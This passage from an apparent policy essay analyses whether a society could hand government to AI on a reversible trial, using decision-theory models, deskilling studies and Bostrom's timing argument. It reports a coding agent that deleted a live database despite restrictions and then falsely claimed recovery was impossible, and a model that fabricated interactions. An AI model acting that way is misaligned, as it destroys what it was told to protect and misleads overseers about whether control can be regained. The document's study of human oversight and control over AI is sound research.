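Paul's account of revelation suggests a more favourable view of the change. If people choose a new life partly to discover what they will come to care about, their approval of that life is one of the things they set out to discover. An adult who has learned to love opera doesn't usually think her bored teenage self was the better judge. Citizens who began a trial dreading the loss of politics might find that they had overrated it. If so, they lose nothing by not going back, since they have seen both lives and chosen one.

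Approval alone can't show whether people have learned something or merely adapted. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) discuss the idea that law and policy should promote people's welfare as those people judge it. They conclude that this test gives no unique answer for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. Citizens who were glad to have lived through a trial might have been equally glad to have refused it.

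Attachment makes such reports even harder to interpret. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their particular children exist. People in an AI-run society would have friendships, marriages and children that would not have existed otherwise. They could mistake their gladness about these for evidence that AI government is good.

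The calculation shows how much the result depends on which view is right. Suppose that once people approve of a bad AI-run world, a period in it is worth 10 by their new standards instead of −10, and that being able to leave doesn't change their chance of coming to approve. The table uses a 0.6 chance of a good AI-run world and values the first period by present standards throughout.

| Chance that people come to approve of a bad AI-run world | Trial, by present standards | Irrevocable handover, by present standards | Trial, by later standards | Irrevocable handover, by later standards |
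|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Being able to reverse the handover is worth 4 − 4c whether outcomes are judged by people's old values or their new ones. The trial and the irrevocable handover differ only when people find themselves in a bad AI-run world, still dislike it and leave, and in that case both sets of values favor leaving. Under these assumptions, someone can therefore prefer the trial without deciding whether people who later approve of AI control have become wiser or had their values damaged.

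She does have to choose between present and later standards when she compares the trial with keeping control. For the pessimists, a trial with c at 0.5 is worth −1 by present standards, so they should refuse it, but 5 by later standards, so they should begin at once.

### Flexibility for unknown tastes

Economists have a theory of choice for people who do not know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who first chooses a set of options and later picks one thing from it. A traveller packing one bag might take a novel, a textbook or both. If she knew which she would want to read, the other would add nothing. Somebody with a preference for flexibility ranks any set at least as high as every smaller set inside it, and she may strictly prefer taking both books to taking either alone. Kreps proved that, given a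 further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a set A can then be written as

U(A) = Σₛ max u(a, s),

where the maximum is over the items a in the set. For each possible future taste s, the formula finds the best item by that taste, and then it adds up the results. Suppose that the traveller might be lazy, in which case the novel is worth 3 and the textbook 1, or studious, in which case the novel is worth 1 and the textbook 4. The novel alone is worth 3 + 1 = 4 and the textbook alone 1 + 4 = 5, but together they are worth 3 + 4 = 7.

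In Kreps's terms, a trial leaves a society with two options, while an irrevocable handover leaves it with one. Kreps's formula assumes that people will choose the option they prefer under their future tastes, and it counts the value of that choice in full by those later tastes. So the prospect that people's values will change is no objection to keeping options open, because in Kreps's theory flexibility is valuable when people are uncertain about what those values will be.

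Paul might object that people facing a transformation cannot list their possible future tastes, but later economists have relaxed the requirement that they do so. Nehring (1999) treats a preference for flexibility as a response to unforeseen contingencies by people who expect to be surprised but don't know by what. Ahn and Sarver compare the tastes a person seems to prepare for when she chooses a set of options with the tastes she reveals when she later picks from it. They work out when the two match and when she has completely overlooked some of her later tastes. A society asked to give up human control could easily make that mistake, since it might develop tastes that nobody has ever had. If its citizens placed no value on being able to regain control, the reason might be only that they had failed to imagine wanting to.

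### Conserving for people who may want something else

Uncertainty about future tastes does not always justify caution, however. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, ask how quickly a society should use up a resource such as oil if later generations may value it differently. In their model, at some unknown date the benefit of using the resource rises by a proportion α with probability q, or falls by a proportion β with probability 1 − q. The average change is

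Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ is 1, as when the benefit is equally likely to rise or fall by half, society should use the oil exactly as if tastes would never change. If the chance of a rise is 0.6 instead, Γ is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and society should save more oil for later.

Beltratti and colleagues attribute this to their planner being averse to risks in consumption but neutral about risks in preferences. Another explanation is that multiplying every benefit from oil by the same number doesn't change the best plan for using the remaining oil. Learning what later generations want would therefore change nobody's decision, so it has no instrumental value. Learning what people want would change decisions about a handover, because people who came to hate AI government would leave and people who came to love it would stay.

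People value forests and landscapes for their existence as well as for what they can extract from them. Beltratti and colleagues find that uncertainty about future tastes may then lead society to preserve more or less than it would if tastes were fixed. If there is only a small chance that later generations will care more, society should preserve less. Beltratti and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that later generations will live in a more synthetic world and "may be pleased with that". Someone might make the same argument about an AI-run society and conclude that people today should not sacrifice much to preserve a form of self-government that their descendants may not want.

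The timing of a change in preferences can matter too. In *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004) assume that how much people enjoy consumption depends on the state of the environment. Whether society should be more careful then depends on how impatient it is, how fast nature regenerates, nature's initial condition, and which way tastes are likely to move. If the change will come at a known date far in the future, present policy should be almost the same as if no change were coming. That conclusion does not carry over to an irrevocable handover, because a planner who consumes nature gradually can adjust as the date approaches, while a society that has handed over everything cannot.

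In both of these models, tastes change independently of the planner's decision. Ayong Le Kama's *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences* instead lets the chance of a change depend on the state of the resource. This is much closer to Paul's problem. People who grow up without forests or elections may not miss them, so a decision to use something up can also produce a generation that sees no harm in having done so.

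### Whose standards the argument needs

When the choice itself affects people's values, the option to reverse it may be worth different amounts by present and later standards. Suppose that people reconcile themselves more readily to what they cannot change. In a bad AI-run world, they come to approve with probability 0.2 if they can still leave and 0.7 if they cannot. By present standards, a reversible trial is worth 7.2 and an irrevocable handover 4. By later standards, the trial is worth 8.8 and the handover 9.6. Somebody who relied on later standards would then have to recommend the irrevocable handover because it makes people content, and by the same reasoning would have to recommend a lobotomy.

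Judging by present standards can give an equally awkward result. A society might hand control to AI systems for a trial period to end hunger, and the systems might succeed. After some years without hunger, its citizens might care more about governing themselves and end the trial. If d is the probability that people abandon a world that is good by present standards, the trial is worth 8 − 6d − 4c by those standards. With d at 0.6 and c at 0.2, it is worth 3.6, less than the irrevocable handover, so people who trusted only their present values would want to bind their successors to AI control.

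Such a wish can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, he wants her to think he has ceased to exist. A man like that might sensibly arrange to give the money away before he can change his mind. Kreps's theory can't represent this preference, because it never ranks a smaller set of options above a larger one that contains it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory so that a person may prefer commitment in some contingencies.

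So neither standard always supports keeping the option to return to human control. A third standard would trust the judgement of people who have lived under AI and can still choose human control. This would exclude contentment that people develop only because they have no alternative, and it would respect citizens who end a successful trial because they want to govern themselves. But it would not help if the trial impaired their judgement, as a lobotomy would. People who stayed outside the trial would keep their old values, but if Paul is right, they could not know what living under AI is like.

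The length of a trial affects both how much people learn and how much they change. If a trial exposes a bad AI-run world with probability a, and people who would otherwise leave come to approve of it with probability c, the option to go back is worth 4a(1 − c) by present standards. With a short trial, where a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the option is worth 1.8. With a longer one, where a is 0.9 and c is 0.4, it is worth about 2.2. With a very long one, where a is 1 and c is 0.8, it is worth only 0.8, because the trial is certain to expose a bad world but people will probably no longer want to leave it.

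## Can control be handed to AI on trial and then taken back?

Much of the value of a reversible trial comes from the cases where AI control turns out badly and people go back to governing themselves. Most of the calculations so far have included no loss from going back. In practice, people would need trained officials, working institutions and some independence from the AI systems they were removing, and all of these could weaken during the trial.

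### How going back becomes expensive

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect such decay. If firms and workers expect AI systems to take over a task, they have less reason to keep up training for it, and they may stop before the systems can do the task. A student who expects AI systems to draft all future laws will not spend five years learning how. If a country ended its trial after ten years, its older officials would have forgotten some of their work, and hardly any younger ones would have learned it.

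Governments could also come to need their citizens less. States have relied on citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance pushed states to educate people and extend political rights. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its people. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, but automated security forces might not. Citizens who wanted to end a trial of AI control might then be unable to pressure their government by withholding taxes, labour or obedience.

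Measures that protect people in one way can make them more dependent in another. If AI systems displaced most workers, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic power over its citizens, and the citizens would have lost their economic power over the state. Anyone who voted to switch the systems off would be voting to cut off their own income.

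The return cost would also depend on other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect that states which keep people in charge of defence, regulation and the economy may fall behind those that don't. A country that ended its trial alone would go back to human administrators while its rivals kept faster AI systems. Its return cost could therefore rise during the trial even if its own officials lost none of their skills.

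Kulveit and colleagues support these arguments mainly with historical parallels, which are open to dispute. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. A country with equally strong institutions might keep them intact through a trial. On the other hand, Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies and governments give people what they want fairly well. Someone who thinks governments already ignore most of their citizens would be more pessimistic about a trial, because institutions that cannot fix familiar problems are unlikely to take control back from AI in an orderly way.

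Unlike gradual disempowerment, which nobody chooses, a planned trial can have an end date and a body responsible for deciding what happens then. The incentives to keep going would remain, but people would have to notice them.

### A model of lost capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how long governments that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could still take back control from it. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to push governments from one visible crisis to the next. Each crisis takes money and experts away from long-term planning, and the government then relies more on AI because its own staff can no longer do the work. Sahoo calls this a capacity cascade. It eventually reaches a "reversibility threshold", where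 rebuilding the lost capacity would cost so much that no institution would choose to pay for it.

The central equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α).

C is people's capacity to contest and change AI decisions, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss of capacity from delegating everything, at 0.08, and α, a further loss that applies only in years when people don't use their remaining capacity, at 0.09. A society that delegated everything and never used its remaining capacity would keep 83% of that capacity each year, leaving about 39% after five years and 16% after ten.

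In Sahoo's simulations, a society with these rates reaches the reversibility threshold in 15 to 20 years. It takes 40 to 50 years if decay is slower and 8 to 12 if it is faster. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the threshold by only 5 to 10 years.

These dates deserve little confidence. One of Sahoo's sources for how fast skills fade is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is a poor fit for claims about losing professional expertise. Sahoo also checks the model against the United States federal budget and puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of the total. That would make the whole budget about $174 billion, but it was more than $2 trillion.

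The equation has no term that lets capacity grow, although real governments can train new staff. Under the equation, a society that keeps delegating must therefore eventually fall below any threshold. This explains why people reach the threshold at every rate of decay tested, which Sahoo treats as a robust finding. The equation is still useful for showing that the loss depends on how much people delegate and whether they stay in practice, both of which the designers of a trial could control.

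Sahoo's own remedies work this way. Governments would give long-term institutions budgets that are protected even in a crisis. They would also reserve some major decisions for people, even if AI systems would decide better, because people get worse at deliberating if they never do it. Sahoo accepts that this would be inefficient. It would also make a trial less informative, since each reserved decision makes the society less like the AI-run one the trial is meant to test.

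### Formal and real authority

Officials can also lose control while they keep their jobs. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a study of AI advice in business, uses the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If an AI system writes three budgets and a minister picks one, she has formal authority, but the system has settled most of what the budget will contain.

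The same can happen to the decision to end a trial. A parliament might keep the legal right to end it but depend on the AI systems for statistics on how it was going and for an estimate of how hard it would be to take back control. That estimate could be wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting what it could change. It then reported, incorrectly, that recovery was impossible. A parliament that believed a similar report about its civil service might give up on taking back control when it could still have done so.

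Park is also concerned with the companies that supply AI systems. These companies train their models to favour certain values, a process called alignment, and a customer cannot undo this by rewording instructions. Park gave several models 20 decisions with two options each and tried to change their recommendations by adding circumstances such as a crisis or pressure from competitors. Meta's Llama model changed its recommendations much less readily after alignment training than before, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

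Park also calculates how large a change in behaviour would be needed. If a model recommends one option with probability p, the smallest change that would stop it from favouring that option is

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)],

on a standard scale of how far apart two probability distributions are. This is 0.51 if p is 0.9 and 2.76 if p is 0.999.

Some rigidity is welcome, because a system should refuse to help with a massacre however a minister words the request. But a government that relied on such a system would share control with the supplier. If the government disliked how the system weighed the interests of pensioners against those of children, it might be unable to change this. It would then have to accept the system's priorities or take back control entirely, with all the difficulty that involves.

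### The return cost in numbers

Let K be the return cost, measured on the same scale as the outcomes in the handover example. Suppose again that a trial reveals for certain whether the AI-run world is good. If it is bad, people can pay K to leave or lose another 10 by staying, so they leave only if K is less than 10. With a 0.6 chance of a good AI-run world, the trial is worth

8 − 0.4 × min(K, 10).

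| Return cost K | Trial, if the chance of a good AI-run world is 0.6 | Trial, if the chance is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 10 or more | 4 | −4 |

An irrevocable handover is worth 4 at the better odds and −4 at the worse ones. Optimists should therefore prefer a trial even if taking control back would be fairly hard, and they lose nothing by choosing one if it would be prohibitively hard. Pessimists can get 0 by never handing over control, so they should refuse a trial if it would be too hard to end, meaning that K is more than about 3.3.

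Sahoo's rates give a rough idea of how much K could vary. Suppose K is 10 if human capacity has to be rebuilt from nothing, and proportionately less if only part of it has been lost. If people delegated everything and let their capacity lie idle during a ten-year trial, they would lose 40% of it at Sahoo's slow rates, 84% at the middle rates and 97% at the fast ones. At the better odds, the trial would then be worth 6.4, 4.6 or 4.1 respectively. With a free return, the trial is worth 4 more than an irrevocable handover. Most of that advantage could survive or almost all of it could disappear, depending on rates that nobody has measured properly.

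Spending money to keep people in practice may be worthwhile. At the middle rates, K is 8.4. If training and exercises costing 1 reduced K to 2, the trial would be worth 8 − 1 − 0.8 = 6.2 instead of 4.6.

Over a longer future, people should accept a much higher return cost to leave a bad AI-run world. If there are ten periods and the trial takes one, leaving avoids a loss of 90. But the people alive in the second period would bear the whole return cost, K, and get only 10 of the benefit. If K were 20 and they thought only of themselves, they would stay, even though leaving would be worthwhile overall, and the people who came after them would lose another 80.

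### Measured loss of skill

Doctors have supplied some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomized trial with 685 patients in which this help raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

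Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who have become used to this help perform without it. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* discusses their study, which appeared in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Sánchez reports that the detection rate in those unassisted colonoscopies was 22.4%, down about a fifth from 28.4% before the centres had AI.

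According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and the researchers concluded that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. But some centres may have started high partly by luck, and their rates would then probably have fallen anyway. Sánchez also warns that before-and-after studies cannot rule out other changes in between, and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

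A Norwegian study was designed more like a reversible trial. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

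| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group's detection rate from before the doctors had AI to after it was removed, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor kept what they gained.

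The study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error would allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, though the two studies counted different things. Other work is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that training with AI improved their later performance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also treats that study's result as reassuring.

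In all of this research, doctors still did the colonoscopies themselves while AI pointed things out. Officials in an AI-run society would be more like doctors who had stopped doing colonoscopies, so they would probably lose more skill. How quickly they could regain it would matter as much as how much they lost. If a retired official needed six months of practice to become competent again, a country could plan for that, but it could not plan in the same way for losing everyone who knew how to train her.

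### What a pilot can show

Ullmann-Margalit's advice to put off the point of no return suggests starting with only some of a society's decisions. AI systems might run one ministry while officials in the others stay in practice. Suppose such a pilot covers a tenth of all decisions, costs nothing to end, and gives the right answer about AI government with probability a. With a 0.6 chance of a good AI-run world, the tenth is worth 0.2 in the first period. In the second, people hand over everything or take everything back, depending on the result, which is worth 10a − 4. The pilot is better than an immediate irrevocable handover if

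0.2 + 10a − 4 > 4,

so it has to be right more than 78% of the time. The size of the pilot makes little difference in itself. With a hundredth of decisions the figure is 79.8%, and with half of them it is 70%. As with a forecast, being right 62% of the time is enough if there are ten periods instead of two.

A pilot can also be better than a full trial if the full trial is hard to reverse. A pilot that is right 90% of the time is worth 5.2. A full trial that always reveals the truth is worth more than that only if K is below 7. At Sahoo's middle rates, K is 8.4 after ten years, so the less accurate pilot would be better.

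It is much harder to say whether a small pilot could be right 78% of the time. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop for a month. Yan and colleagues report that the model made up an interaction and then other things related to it, until people corrected it and it eventually recovered. Nobody explained what had set this off or why it stopped. The experiment revealed a weakness and did little harm. It could not show what would have happened if AI systems had also run the shop's suppliers and its bank, or if nobody had been left to correct the model. Since people could close the shop whenever they liked, the experiment also showed nothing about permanent control.

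A month without serious failures would have been weak evidence that the model was reliable. Suppose a good system never fails seriously, while a bad one fails seriously at random, about twice a year. A month-long pilot would expose the bad system about 15% of the time. In the handover example, a pilot covering a tenth of decisions is better than an immediate irrevocable handover if it exposes a bad system more than 45% of the time, assuming it never raises a false alarm. At two failures a year, the pilot would have to last a little under four months to reach that threshold.

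If a bad system fails only once in twenty years, as it might with a war or a financial collapse, the pilot has to last about twelve years. A limited pilot could perhaps run that long. By Sahoo's equation with the middle rates, people who delegated a tenth of their decisions and kept using their skills for the rest would have about 91% of their capacity left after twelve years, compared with about 11% if they delegated everything and stopped using their skills.

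But a long pilot does not guarantee that people will notice what is wrong. Sánchez describes an AI system that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers who tested it found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the right patient only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Sánchez also reports that doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. A government that wanted to learn from a pilot would need people outside the pilot to keep their own records and compare results.

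Supervision makes a pilot's results harder to interpret. In the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who could not. The model alone scored 92%. If officials had to approve every decision in a pilot, AI government might look worse than it would be without them, or it might look better because they could catch mistakes before they did harm. Either way, people would be testing government by officials and AI together, and would have to guess how the AI systems would do alone.

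### Taking control back more than once

Yan and colleagues model a supervisor who can switch a project back and forth between a person who uses AI as an assistant and an AI system working alone. The person costs more but can check the AI's work. Mistakes come in clusters, because each one temporarily makes others more likely. For example, a coding agent might misread a failed test, edit the wrong file and then make another mistake based on the result. The supervisor watches for mistakes, decides how much checking to do and how readily to switch, and pays a fee for every switch.

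To test whether mistakes cluster, Yan and colleagues checked whether earlier mistakes helped predict later ones in two sets of records, one from coding agents and one from a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with competing goals and constraints. Earlier mistakes helped in both, although the test data from the coding agents contained only 52 mistakes. The rest of the results come from simulations, where a supervisor who switched control between the AI and a person in response to mistakes did better than one who always left the AI in charge or one who always kept a person in charge.

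When Yan and colleagues raised the fee, the supervisor switched less often and stayed longer with whichever arrangement the project had started with. Projects that started under AI spent less time under human control, and those that started under a person spent more. Societies could be affected in a similar way if control were hard to take back. Two countries with the same evidence about AI government might end up with different arrangements, one under AI control and the other under human control, simply because of who was in charge when switching became hard.

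Projects also spent less time under human control when it cost more. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of having a person in charge from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the share of time that projects started under AI spent under human control fell from 76% to about 14%. The person was as capable as before but had become too expensive to use. Likewise, if human officials came to seem an unnecessary expense, a society could stop taking control back long before it lost the ability to do so.

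In some ways the model makes it too easy to take control back. The supervisor learns of mistakes immediately, and the person is just as capable after a long period of AI control as before it. Yan and colleagues note that mistakes could pile up if people were slow to notice them. Their model also leaves out emergencies in which someone would have to override the AI at once.

### From some decisions to all decisions

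A successful pilot gives people a reason to let AI systems keep making the kind of decision it covered. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* how much more people would need before they could reasonably hand over every decision. They consider a person who is unsure what an AI agent believes and values, and ask when she should prefer its choices to her own.

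Suppose first that she and the agent have the same values. For her to let it make any decision whatever, she must trust its beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect the same:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

If their values may differ, the requirement is even stricter. Once she learned what the agent believed and valued, she would have to adopt its preferences between any two courses of action. Herrmann and colleagues think people will rarely be able to meet these conditions.

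Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about investments. Herrmann and colleagues also imagine a woman who thinks there is an even chance of rain. Her adviser always puts the chance at 60% or 40%, but he is far too cautious, because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. She can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it rains. On her own she would break even on average, but if she lets him decide, he buys only when it is going to rain, and she gains 25 cents on average.

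If the ticket costs 90 cents, he never buys it. She would not have bought it on her own either, so she loses nothing by leaving the decision to him. But if she heard him say 60%, she would want to buy, because she knows this means it will rain. She can therefore be right to let him handle all her bets on rain even though she would disagree with some of his choices.

By the same reasoning, a successful pilot in hospital purchasing could justify letting AI systems buy hospital supplies permanently, even if their priorities differed somewhat from the public's. But an AI system that buys hospital supplies does not have to decide whether to start a war, or whether to let people remove it from power. Irrevocably handing over a whole society is closer to delegating every decision, including those nobody has thought of yet. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may face decisions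 that people would never have faced themselves, such as automated negotiations with very high stakes.

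## What does waiting cost, and can refusing be irreversible too?

A pilot that runs for twelve years delays a permanent handover by at least twelve years. If AI systems would have governed well, people go without the benefits during that time, and anyone who dies before the pilot ends never gets them. In the handover example so far, this loss is one period, worth 2 on average. The example assumes that everybody survives the wait and that people can still hand over control when it ends.

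### Deaths during a delay

The fullest argument against long delays is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In his view, launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the surgery will still die.

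Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, superintelligence cures ageing, and everyone then faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

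so people gain by launching unless the risk is above about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

He then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the present risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

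(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or no time at all if this is negative. It follows that people should launch once the risk is down to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which gives the last column below.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
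| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and progress on safety is moderate, because rapid progress soon ends the wait and very slow progress means waiting gains little. Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year and expect no progress on safety, his formulas give a highest acceptable risk of about 44% instead of 97%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away.

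Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study it directly. He advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

Bostrom also gives people the option of testing the system during the pause and launching sooner if it passes. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, though the risk rises slightly. People do better with tests in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

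### Whose deaths, and whose future

The death rate in the model is too high for short delays. A rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but about 62 million people actually die each year (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people who have 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year. With the lower rate, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting a little longer is worthwhile if the risk is above about 6%, instead of 19%.

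Critics have objected more to what Bostrom counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom considers only people alive today, focuses mostly on their well-being rather than their other preferences, and does not mention their consent. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that ordinary people also want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Another commenter argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

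Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this standpoint is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He had deliberately left out people who do not exist yet. He also noted that his 2003 work showed that if future people count, even very long delays can be best, provided they make extinction less likely.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes humanity's survival as the goal. According to Bostrom's summary of the model, people should launch AGI once the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept more.

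The two standards can lead to very different waiting times. Suppose other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people should wait 9.4 years and launch when the risk is 19%.

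Delay carries risk even by the stricter standard. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligent AI could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it lowers total risk only if AI is a large enough part of that total. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a single AI laboratory. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but during that month people still face danger from the systems the laboratory has already built.

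### Cures without a handover

Bostrom's patients would live longer because of better medicine, which people could have without giving up control of their society. For example, an AI system could design a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and human officials could approve it. The 170,000 daily deaths are a reason not to delay handing over control only to the extent that the cures require it.

Bostrom partly allows for this. He says that medical breakthroughs might come from specialised AI systems that don't need to be fully deployed, in which case people should wait much longer. If they became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years to launch. That wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. He does not estimate how likely such breakthroughs are.

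Human control could still cause deaths, for example if officials spent ten years checking a drug that AI systems could safely approve in one. But AI systems could approve the drug just as quickly during a reversible trial. If the lives they saved in the first period were worth an extra L, an irrevocable handover would be worth 4 + L and a trial 8 + L. Preventing these deaths is therefore a reason to begin soon, but not to make the handover permanent.

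### When the offer expires

People who wait might lose the chance to hand over control well. A careful developer could lose its lead to a reckless one, or a rival country could take over first. Bostrom notes that a leading developer's pause ends when its competitors catch up, and that any lead is now only a few months.

Suppose that the offer to hand over control disappears during the first period with probability one third, and that people then stay under human control, which is worth 0. Waiting and learning is worth two thirds of 6, which is 4, the same as handing over now. If the offer is more likely than that to disappear, people should hand over control at once. Suppose instead that when the offer disappears, a rival imposes its own AI government on everyone, with only a 0.4 chance that it is good. The second period is then worth −2 rather than 0, which lowers the value of waiting to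 about 3.3.

For an individual, death has the same effect as a lapsed offer. If a third of the population died during the first period and gained nothing from a later handover, waiting would again be worth 4 per person. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, a third of the people now alive would die within about 16 years.

Two countries can also create a deadline by each fearing that the other will hand control to AI first. Suppose each expects 6 if both wait and 4 if it hands over immediately. If each thinks the other is more than one third likely to move first, and that it would then lose its own chance and get 0, both will hand over immediately, even though each would prefer that both wait. A verifiable agreement to wait would therefore be worth 2 to each. Bostrom suggests a similar agreement between the United States and China, which might suspend large training runs for a fixed period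 and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### A long future

As the ten-period example showed, the case for learning first is stronger when the future is longer. Over N periods, handing over control now is worth 2N, and waiting one period to learn is worth 6(N − 1).

| Number of periods | Hand over now | Wait one period and learn | Waiting is better if the chance that the offer expires is below |
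|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 54 | 63% |
| 100 | 200 | 594 | 66% |

A longer future makes people more willing to risk losing the offer, but only up to a point. The figure in the last column never exceeds two thirds, because people who hand over control without knowing still get 2 per period, a third of the 6 they could expect if they knew. So an offer that is 70% likely to disappear is worth taking now, however long the future is.

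Expiry matters more when people learn slowly. Suppose there are 100 periods and people need ten of them to learn. If the offer has a 5% chance of disappearing in each period, waiting is worth about 323, still more than the 200 they would get by handing over control now. If the chance is 10%, waiting is worth only about 188.

These sums count later generations equally. Bostrom also imagines a long future, but he reaches a different conclusion because that future belongs to people alive today, who can enjoy it only if they survive until the launch. A delay may deprive a 75-year-old of centuries of life while barely affecting her great-grandchildren.

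### How waiting turns into refusal

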